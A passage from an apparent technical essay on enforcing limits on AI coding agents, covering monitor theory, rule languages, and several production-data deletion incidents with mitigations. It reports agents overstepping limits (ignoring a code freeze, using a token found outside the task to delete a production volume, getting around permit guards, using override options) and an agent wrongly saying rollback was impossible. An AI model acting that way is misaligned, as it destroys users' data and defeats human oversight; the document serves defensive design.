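How quickly the run ends depends on where the check sits. Carlini's agents ran inside an endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one finished. A stop file could replace the endless condition:

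```
while STOP does not exist:
    run one agent session
```

This check happens only between sessions. If all 16 agents worked around the clock for two weeks, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours, so a user who created the file just after a session began could wait hours before the next check.

Checking for the stop file before every tool call is much faster. In Claude Code, a hook can refuse every call while the file exists. Refusals alone don't end the run, so the outer loop must also check for the file. The hook should also have `onFailure` set to `block`.

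A stop file does not interrupt a command that is already running, because the harness checks for the file only before it starts a command, and the command itself does not check for it. If an agent begins a ten-minute database update and the user creates the stop file five seconds later, the update still runs to the end. Killing the process would stop the update sooner, but it carries the same risk to the database as a timeout.

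If the harness checks for the stop file before each call, the longest delay is roughly the longest command plus the longest model call. With commands limited to 120 seconds and model calls to 60, the agent starts nothing new more than about three minutes after the file appears. Without a command timeout, the delay has no upper limit.

The stop file also has to be somewhere that every harness can read and no agent can delete. Agents in separate containers or worktrees have separate copies of the project, so a stop file in one copy doesn't stop agents working in the others. A shared folder that the agents can read but not write to meets both requirements. If the user forgets to remove the file afterwards, the next run ends immediately, which is much easier to notice than a stale task lock.

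## What checking each action can and cannot guarantee

A stop file and the right timeouts can guarantee that the agent starts nothing new after a few minutes, but not that it finishes the job. Most hard limits can likewise rule out certain events but can't make the agent succeed. A theorem from 2000 explains why, and a much older one explains why even ruling events out is harder than it looks.

### Safety and liveness

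Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens while a program runs, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. The bad event need not be dangerous. For example, "at most 50 turns" is a safety property whose bad event is turn 51.

The exact definitions treat a run as a sequence of actions, which may go on forever. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give them in symbols. In words:

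- A requirement is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation can put things right.
- A requirement is a liveness property if every finite run, however badly it has gone so far, has some continuation that meets it.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break a policy. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

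1. The monitor sees one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. The monitor can't see the future, and the program may stop at any moment. If the run is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to halt it there, even if later steps would have repaired it.
3. The monitor has to act at some particular step, so every violation must show up after finitely many steps.

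Together, these conditions mean that every bad run goes wrong for good at some definite point, which is the definition of a safety property.

"The task gets finished" fails the second condition. The task is unfinished at the start of every run, so a monitor that halted unfinished runs would halt all of them immediately. Having the monitor wait longer doesn't help, because an agent that has failed for 40 turns might still succeed on the next one.

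When a coding harness refuses an action, it usually lets the agent try another, but according to Schneider, adding that option doesn't make any more policies enforceable.

| Requirement | Kind | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| at most *N* turns | safety | yes |
| no command whose text matches this list | safety | yes |
| no third edit after two failed repairs | safety | yes |
| no merge before the tests pass | safety | yes |
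| the user never waits over ten minutes for a result | safety | no |
| the run eventually ends | liveness | only by enforcing something stricter |
| the task gets finished | liveness | no |

The ten-minute wait shows that some safety properties are out of reach too. Halting the agent doesn't stop the clock, so the user keeps waiting. In a similar example, Schneider notes that a bound in execution steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps. (A timeout on the agent itself is also enforceable if the harness can kill the process.)

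To make sure a run ends, a turn limit enforces a stricter safety property, namely that the run ends within a set number of turns. This also rules out longer runs that would have ended on their own.

Adding a limit never breaks an existing safety guarantee, because it only removes possible runs. But it may remove the runs in which the agent would have finished, and an agent that can't do anything still satisfies every rule in the first four rows.

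### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress the program's actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor lets the program continue as if its actions had taken effect, but hides them from everyone else until the whole sequence is acceptable and then releases it, similar to the way a database handles a transaction.

A monitor that holds edits back can prevent half-finished work, such as the ten-file rename that a step limit cut short, by releasing all ten edits together or none. A halting monitor has to let the first edit through before it is clear whether the other nine will follow.

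This technique can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. One example is a policy requiring any run that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the audit occurs. If the audit never occurs, the run looks empty from outside, and the policy accepts an empty run. The monitor therefore can't guarantee that a coding task gets finished. It could insert a test run or a log entry, but it could insert a missing bug fix only if it already had the fix.

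Some actions can't be delayed until later events are known. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of sending an email and acting on the reply, which can't come until the email is sent. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this to AI agents. A gate in front of irreversible tool calls can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It can't undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would also break runs in which the confirmation would have come. Such a gate can enforce only safety policies, and only those that depend on history its memory can represent.

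File changes are easier to hold back. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, write or delete files, and holds its network requests in a local proxy. It then translates these records into actions such as "copy" and "upload" and checks them against a policy. It applies the file changes only if the policy permits every action.

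In Tether's main example, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because it carries the "sensitive" label along with the copied data. A list of forbidden command texts would have to allow both uploads or refuse both.

### Why no check can predict every deletion

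Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect checker. Given the text of any program, it always answers, correctly, whether running the program will delete `notes.txt`. Now take any program P and any input *x*, and write a new program Q:

```
simulate P on input x, without touching any real file
delete notes.txt
```

If P halts on *x*, the simulation ends and Q deletes the file. If P runs forever, Q never reaches its second line. So the checker's answer about Q also tells us whether P halts on *x*. Deciding this for every program and input is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do it, so a perfect deletion checker can't exist.

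The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Many programs are easy to judge, and a checker can be right about all of those. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so a checker could in principle work through every possible state of the machine, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

The theorem concerns predicting a program's behavior from its text. "No program ever deletes `notes.txt`" is still a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it without prediction by checking each deletion request just before the operating system carries it out. Whether a policy is enforceable depends on which events the monitor can observe. A harness that receives only the command `python3 setup.py` can't reliably determine what the script will delete, while the operating system receives each deletion as a separate request.

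Rules can be as hard to analyse as programs. Ray shows, by another reduction from the halting problem, that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no general procedure can decide whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. Ray also gives a restricted language that software can analyse, in which counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed numbers. That is enough for quotas and spending caps, so designers lose little by keeping a rule language simple.

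### Refusing whatever can't be proved harmless

A checker can be useful without classifying every program correctly. It can label each program "proved harmless" or "unproven", and the harness can refuse every unproven one. If the proofs are correct, no harmful program gets through, but the undecidability result means that the harness must also refuse some harmless ones. Fail-safe defaults involve the same trade-off, though an allowlist gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because a rule that allows `npm test` permits whatever the project's test files do.

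If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether cautiously assumes that data passed between them, even if the second file contains nothing from the first. On two sets of coding tasks, it blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. That error rate seems acceptable for work with confidential files, but a team that starts a hundred runs every night might find a few harmless ones blocked each morning.

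Ray tested a small language model as a gate on an assistant's tool calls. It cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Because the gate relied on a model's judgement, it could not guarantee that the calls it allowed were safe, despite its false alarms.

### Anderson's three conditions

These results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the program can't interfere with it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, turned such assumptions into design requirements. The study, for the US Air Force, dealt with shared computers on which one user might write programs to get at another's secrets. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to data or programs against a list of what each user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

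- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third condition is needed to verify the other two. If the mechanism is too large to check, nobody can know whether it runs every time or resists tampering.

Anderson tested a commercial system of the time against these conditions. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while working on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

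Coding harnesses face a similar dilemma:

| Limit | Always invoked? | Protected from tampering? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn limit | yes, within its own loop | mostly, if the harness keeps the count | yes |
| deny rule on command text | for each tool call, but not for what a permitted program then does | only if the agent can't change the settings | the rule is, but the code that interprets shell syntax may not be |
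| user-written hook | only if somebody has installed it and it starts correctly | only if the agent can't edit the script | depends on the script |

The turn limit does best because it needs little information. Gemini CLI plainly violated the first condition when it failed to apply its listed rules to shell commands. Triggering a rule once would reveal such a fault, but one successful test doesn't show that the harness invokes the rule every time.

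Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a project that broke the first condition by design. Each code change by an agent needed a permit file stating its scope and risk and pointing to evidence that it worked. A server check rejected changes without a permit. Another guard, meant to catch those changes earlier on the agent's own machine, worked only after somebody had run an installer in that copy of the project. Agents tended not to run it because it didn't help with the task at hand. By Meiklejohn's count, they skipped, broke or got around the permit nine times. One of the repairs then made the guard reject every upload.

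Later, a change with a valid permit and passing tests left every page of the application blank, because the tests had checked only the loading screen. The gate had worked as intended, but requiring a permit for every change doesn't guarantee that pages will load. Meiklejohn restored the previous version directly at the hosting service, since going through the gate would have taken about ten minutes during a live event. An emergency route around a gate like this is sensible, provided that only people can use it.

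The system in *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) runs a fixed series of checks, from syntax to behaviour, on each program that a local model writes, and accepts the program only if it passes. It produced a passing program within three attempts in 8 of 9 trials, compared with none of 9 for a simpler repair loop. Iscan claims only better validation success in this small test and expressly disclaims formal correctness and formal safety. The paper also distinguishes safe acceptance from safe writing, because the system writes each candidate over the target file before checking it. A rejected program has therefore already replaced the old one, and if a check runs the program, the program may do damage before the system rejects it.

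### Rule languages and what their proofs cover

Since 2025, researchers have designed rule languages for agents with precisely defined meanings. A precise definition makes proofs possible but doesn't supply them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define exactly how a rule changes a run, but they prove no theorem about safety. With the building blocks they describe, a rule might look like this:

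```
rule @inspect_destructive_code
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to run Python code, the harness tests whether it contains a destructive command and, if so, asks the user. Somebody has to write that test in ordinary code, and the language doesn't guarantee that the test detects every destructive command.

Their evidence is therefore experimental. They report stopping over 90% of risky code. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run (79%), or 91% if one leaves out two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the fault in question. People then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run as harmless. The agent declined all 30 tasks about deleting sensitive files and ran no code for them, so the experiment did not test the rule for that case.

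Wang and colleagues also had a model write the rules. The model's rules caught 87.26% of the risky code, and some of the misses came from rules that covered only the files named in the examples.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, go further and prove properties of the code that makes the decisions. They wrote that code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their main subject is what happens when somebody edits a set of permissions. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system searches these two permissions in that order. A user then widens the first permission to cover either file:

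| Requests | Original permissions | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| delete A, then B | both run | A runs, B refused |
| delete A twice | second refused | both run |

After the edit, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. The edit looks more permissive, but it blocks legitimate work and allows a forbidden deletion. Agenra can certify that an edit preserves every sequence of calls that worked before. On 51 test edits, it certified all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. A certified edit can still be unsafe, because raising a quota preserves all the old sequences but also permits an extra deletion.

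The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time, and they don't cover the Python code that passes calls to the Lean core or the behaviour of the tools. They also can't guarantee that the policy's author remembered to write every necessary rule. In one policy, the agent was supposed to send only the output of a particular clean-up tool, but the rules required only that the text be public, so the system would have let unrelated public text through.

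Tether also has a core written in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial, that no other rule can bypass a required policy, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. In OpenCode, by contrast, swapping two lines can lift a ban. The translation from system calls to actions has no such proof. The researchers tested it with randomly generated sequences of file operations, but these tests can't show that no mistakes remain.

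In testing, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but this result is not part of the proof. The scope excludes attacks through databases or background services, which Tether can block entirely but can't track in detail. It also excludes harmful changes that break no data-flow rule, such as a subtle bug.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states the general form of these guarantees. Its proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves, which is the main appeal of this approach, because nobody can prove much about a language model. The proof does assume that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly identifies each action. The first assumption is the same as Anderson's first condition, and a harness that reads only command text is weakest on the second.

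More expressive rules can't catch what the record leaves out. *VIGIL* (2026) can check a whole run, including the order of events, so a rule could require a backup before any deletion. But that rule is useless if the record shows only that a script ran, not what the script did. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. For most teams, recording which files each command changed is probably a better first step than adopting a more powerful rule language.

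## Deletion incidents and limits outside the agent program

Public accounts of four deletions between July 2025 and September 2026 give enough detail to work out roughly which limits were in force and which others would have applied. They range from a hosting company's technical explanation to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a service for building and hosting applications. During a "code and action freeze", when nobody may change the live system, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

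The freeze was almost certainly a rule in the prompt. This is an inference from Fortune's report that the agent violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, and from the response of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who promised a planning-only mode. According to SaaStr, users previously could not discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk.

Replit also began to separate development databases, which programmers use while building an application, from the production databases that serve its users. Masad wrote that it "should never be possible" for an agent working in development to delete production data. According to Replit's current documentation, the two kinds of database are on different infrastructure, and another provider, Neon, runs the production ones. Unlike the freeze, this separation protects production data even if the model ignores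 its instructions, as long as the agent has no login for the production databases.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. After a deletion, the user should check the provider's recovery options rather than rely on the agent's answer. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context.

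### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it was using the coding tool Cursor, with Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system. The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files at the hosting company Railway. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

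To do this, the agent looked for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, which removed the production database in nine seconds. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

The limits that Crane describes as failing were prompt rules, some from Cursor and some from the project. One, which the model quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. A harness that enforced this rule word for word would still have allowed the deletion, because the agent made it through a request to a hosting company, not a Git command. Crane notes that Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could damage production, but doesn't say whether PocketOS had configured any.

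Railway confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that deletions through Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, while the programming interface (API) that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and recovered PocketOS's data. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) reports that the recovery came two days after the deletion.

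Railway staff already knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, in the Railway support forum post *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) had described deleting the wrong production volume through the same API. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website and that this deletion was permanent.

Some retellings of the PocketOS case are unreliable. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token. Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor was only using Anthropic's model.

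### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal website on July 28, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) is the fullest report and is based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure.

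The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing that structure, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of it. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable copy in which it replays the project's migrations (recorded changes to the structure). *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on the company's blog, explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated migrations.

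The reset affected all 22 tables, which held about 130 entries on software tools as well as users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Antipov describes no limit that could have stopped the command. The agent had broad access, with no isolation, restricted login or manual confirmation. Prisma did have an enforced check against a similar accident. Its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that the tool would require explicit confirmation when it detected an AI agent running `prisma migrate reset`. But the agent in this case ran `diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison, so the check apparently wouldn't have applied.

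### 48,218 files in 103 seconds, September 2026

The evidence for the fourth incident is much weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim, in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises TechRadar's article, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

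According to that summary, the agent was repairing software that analyses stock-options data, and one of its jobs was to rebuild a test environment. The environment contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but link to folders elsewhere. The deletion followed these links into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git data so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history.

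The reported speed is about 470 files a second. If the figures are right, the agent probably started one command that worked through whole folders, because thousands of separate tool calls would have taken far longer. A person watching the screen would have had little time to interrupt it.

### Which of the agent program's own limits would have applied

The table lists the limits mentioned in the accounts and includes estimates of whether other limits would have stopped the damage. All entries below the second row are inferences, since nobody has rerun these incidents with the limits in place.

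| | Replit | PocketOS | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging action | commands on the live database | one request to the hosting company | a comparison with the wrong address | a deletion that followed links |
| Limits mentioned | a prompt rule (the freeze) | prompt rules | none | none |
| Step limit | no | no | no | no |
| Forbidden-command list | only if it named the command | only with a rule on web requests | only with a broad rule on Prisma | probably, with a rule on deletions |
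| Two-strike rule | no | probably not | no | no |
| Lock | only if the database enforced the freeze | no | no | yes, if the agent's account couldn't change the live files |

A step limit would not have prevented the damage in any column, because the damage took only one action or a few. A two-strike rule would have helped little more, since no account mentions two failed repairs before the deletion. At PocketOS, the deletion seems to have been the agent's first attempt to fix the credential problem. A rule requiring the agent to refer every credential problem to the user immediately would have applied there.

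Command lists might have prevented some of these incidents, but only with broad rules. The PocketOS agent used `curl`, an ordinary program for contacting web addresses. If every use of `curl` had required approval, a person would have seen the request, but would have had to recognise the production volume from a string of letters and digits. Approval fatigue makes that check unreliable.

### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

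Many more cases have been reported. Docker, which sells sandboxes, describes one in which Claude Code tried to remove a folder that it had mistakenly named `~`. The shell interpreted that name as the user's home directory and deleted that instead. In another, Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos after the user had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files.

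Collections like this, and vendor tallies such as the security company Cyera's 188 cases, are useful as leads, but each case still needs tracing back to the person affected or the company involved. Otherwise, one event may appear in a tally several times. For example, the AI Incident Database links three reports to the July deletion, and one of them dates it to early August, so a careless reader could count it as two incidents.

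Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how often agents delete data, because it wouldn't include the total number of runs. The rate for 188 deletions would be about one in 5,300 over a million runs in which an agent could reach valuable data, and one in 5.3 million over a billion such runs. The number of deletions is also uncertain, because people are more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a deletion they reversed in ten minutes. The incidents can show how a limit fails, but not which coding agents are safer.

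### Sandboxes for files and the network

A sandbox restricts the program the agent starts and every program launched from it. When any of them tries to change or delete a file, the operating system checks the request against the sandbox's list of writable folders.

A common way to restrict network access is to block direct connections and send all traffic through a small relay program that connects only to listed addresses. A container combines such restrictions with a separate file system. Programs inside it can reach only the container's own files and any folders the user mounts (makes available inside it).

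A file sandbox would probably have contained the September deletion if the test environment had been the only writable folder. The junctions would still have pointed to the live files, but the operating system would have refused to delete anything outside that folder. If the user had mounted the entire project as writable, the sandbox would have permitted the deletion. Mounting the live files as read-only avoids this. Giving the agent a copy does too, but copying a large project takes time and disk space, and somebody has to copy the results back.

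At PocketOS, a sandbox could have hidden the file containing the token from the agent, but many sandboxes restrict writing more tightly than reading and might have left the file readable. The sandbox's network rules could also have blocked Railway's address. But a task in a staging environment hosted by Railway may well need that address, and a list of addresses can't allow a request for a log while blocking a request to delete a volume.

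Databases have the same problem. A sandbox can block all connections to a live database, which would have prevented the July accident, but once it allows a connection, it doesn't distinguish reading a table from emptying it. The user therefore needs to give the agent a separate test database and withhold the live one's address and password.

Setting up a sandbox takes work because the project's compilers, libraries and test services all have to run inside it. If one is missing, the agent may spend many turns trying to fix the resulting error. Agents in Davidovich and colleagues' tests ran out of time more often under such restrictions.

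Isolation has also failed. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on another company (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Credentials that cannot delete

A database checks every instruction against the permissions of the login that sent it. In PostgreSQL, the database system that Supabase uses, two lines can create a login that reads existing tables but can't change them:

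```sql
CREATE ROLE coding_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO coding_agent;
```

The first line creates the login, and the second allows it to read the tables in the standard `public` area. PostgreSQL refuses other operations on those tables unless somebody grants them separately. If Prisma had connected with this login in July, its attempt to empty the tables would have failed with an error.

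That agent's job included repairing the database's structure, which a read-only login can't do. The agent could instead change a test database freely, and a separate release program with its own login could apply the reviewed changes to the live one. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would work similarly. The agent would request a migration, and the service would back up the database and run the migration remotely, so the agent would never hold a login that could change the live data.

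Read-only access is enough for many other jobs. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a Supabase tool that lets coding agents search a project's logs with read-only queries, so they can look for errors in a live system without permission to change anything.

Removing only the permission to delete does not fully protect the data, because a login that can still update rows can replace every customer's name with a blank.

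PocketOS's token had the widest scope that Railway offers. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access:

- **Account tokens** work across everything the user can reach. PocketOS had one of these.
- **Workspace tokens** cover one team's workspace.
- **Project tokens** cover one project, and users can narrow them to one environment, such as staging.
- **OAuth** gives an outside application only the permissions that the user has approved.

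Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab's list contradicts this for environments and projects, since workspace and project tokens restrict where they work. But Abdelwahab doesn't mention a way to restrict tokens to certain operations, which supports that part of Crane's complaint. A token for the staging environment would probably have failed on a production volume, but a project token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete that system's storage.

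A restricted credential helps only if the agent can't find a stronger one. The PocketOS agent searched beyond its task and found a token left in a file. Railway's newer connection for AI tools reduces this risk by having the user sign in through a browser and issuing short-lived tokens that it doesn't store on disk. An agent with a shell can still use any other token on the same computer, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

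Narrow credentials add administrative work. A team has to create separate credentials for each purpose, replace them when they expire and work out which permission is missing when a job fails. It should also search the agent's environment for old tokens, including those in files unrelated to the current task.

### Confirmation and delay in the remote service

The service that stores the data can also refuse to delete it immediately. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the website's 48-hour delay works:

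1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account uses two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. It waits until the time arrives or somebody cancels.
4. If somebody cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise, it deletes the volume permanently.

If an error interrupts this process, Railway clears the scheduled deletion and reports the failure. But the simplified code in the article deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay or lacks details such as the user's identity. A fail-safe version would delay every deletion unless someone with special authority had requested an immediate one. The article doesn't show whether the PocketOS request went through this code.

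With the delay in place, the agent's request would have scheduled the deletion for Sunday afternoon. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the actual deletion, which would have left ample time to cancel. A team that reads its email only on weekdays could miss the chance to cancel an accidental deletion requested on a Friday. Cancelling preserves the data, but the live system may still be down until Railway restores the volume.

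A confirmation step also prevents the outage if the agent can't complete it. Crane suggests having the user type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name stops a person who clicked on the wrong item, but an agent can usually copy the name into its next request, so approval on a separate device is a much stronger safeguard.

Madden points out that when some local database tools refuse to run unattended, the error message includes the option that overrides the refusal, and an agent may simply use it. According to Madden, this is how an agent handling a request about a single field ended up dropping 87 tables. Prisma 8 instead lists the exact operations that would destroy data, and approval covers only those. This is better than approving any data loss, though Madden is promoting the product and concedes that no such tool can stop a program that has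 the database password from connecting directly.

Confirmation also breaks scripts that legitimately delete temporary servers overnight. A delay lets those scripts keep running, but the customer or the provider has to pay for the extra storage, and data a company must erase remains for another two days. Both measures cover only the operations the service treats as deletions. Railway's delay applies to whole volumes, so a similar delay at Supabase would not have stopped Prisma from emptying individual tables through an ordinary database connection.

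### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup limits the loss when every other measure has failed, but only if the action that destroys the original can't also destroy the backup. PocketOS's ordinary backups didn't meet this condition. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, and quotes Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping the volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the API request also triggered a deletion of the backups, which made them look unavailable. On either account, PocketOS couldn't restore them when it needed to.

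Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The recovered data presumably came from these, although Abdelwahab doesn't explicitly say so. The agent's token apparently couldn't erase them, but PocketOS couldn't restore them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible.

The course platform DataTalks.Club also recovered its data with its provider's help. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the platform's production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. AWS restored the data within about a day. A company shouldn't rely on such help unless its contract requires the provider to give it.

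The time between backups determines how much work a deletion can destroy. If a company backs up its data every *T* hours and a deletion comes at a random moment, the company loses *T*/2 hours of changes on average and *T* at most. With a nightly backup, PocketOS would have lost up to a day of bookings. Its copy was three months old, so the company spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

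A separate machine can keep the backup copies out of the agent's reach by collecting them with its own read-only login to the database. The agent's computer then needs no password for the backup storage. Many storage services can also block deletion of a copy until a set date, which protects it even if the agent finds a password.

Source code needs the same separation. In the September case, the Git history was in the same place as the files, so one deletion damaged both. Uploading each commit to a remote repository would have preserved the committed work, as long as the repository blocked overwrites of its history. Git doesn't save files on the project's ignore list, which often includes large data sets, so these files need a separate backup.

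Restoring a backup doesn't unsend an email or reverse a payment, and it removes any legitimate changes made since the backup. Backups also expire. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for six weeks, a system that keeps copies for 30 days has only corrupted ones left. Keeping a few copies for longer takes more storage but can preserve one from before the corruption.

A team can test its setup by trying to delete a spare backup with the agent's credentials, and then restoring another backup to an empty machine. The deletion should fail, and the restored system should contain recent data.
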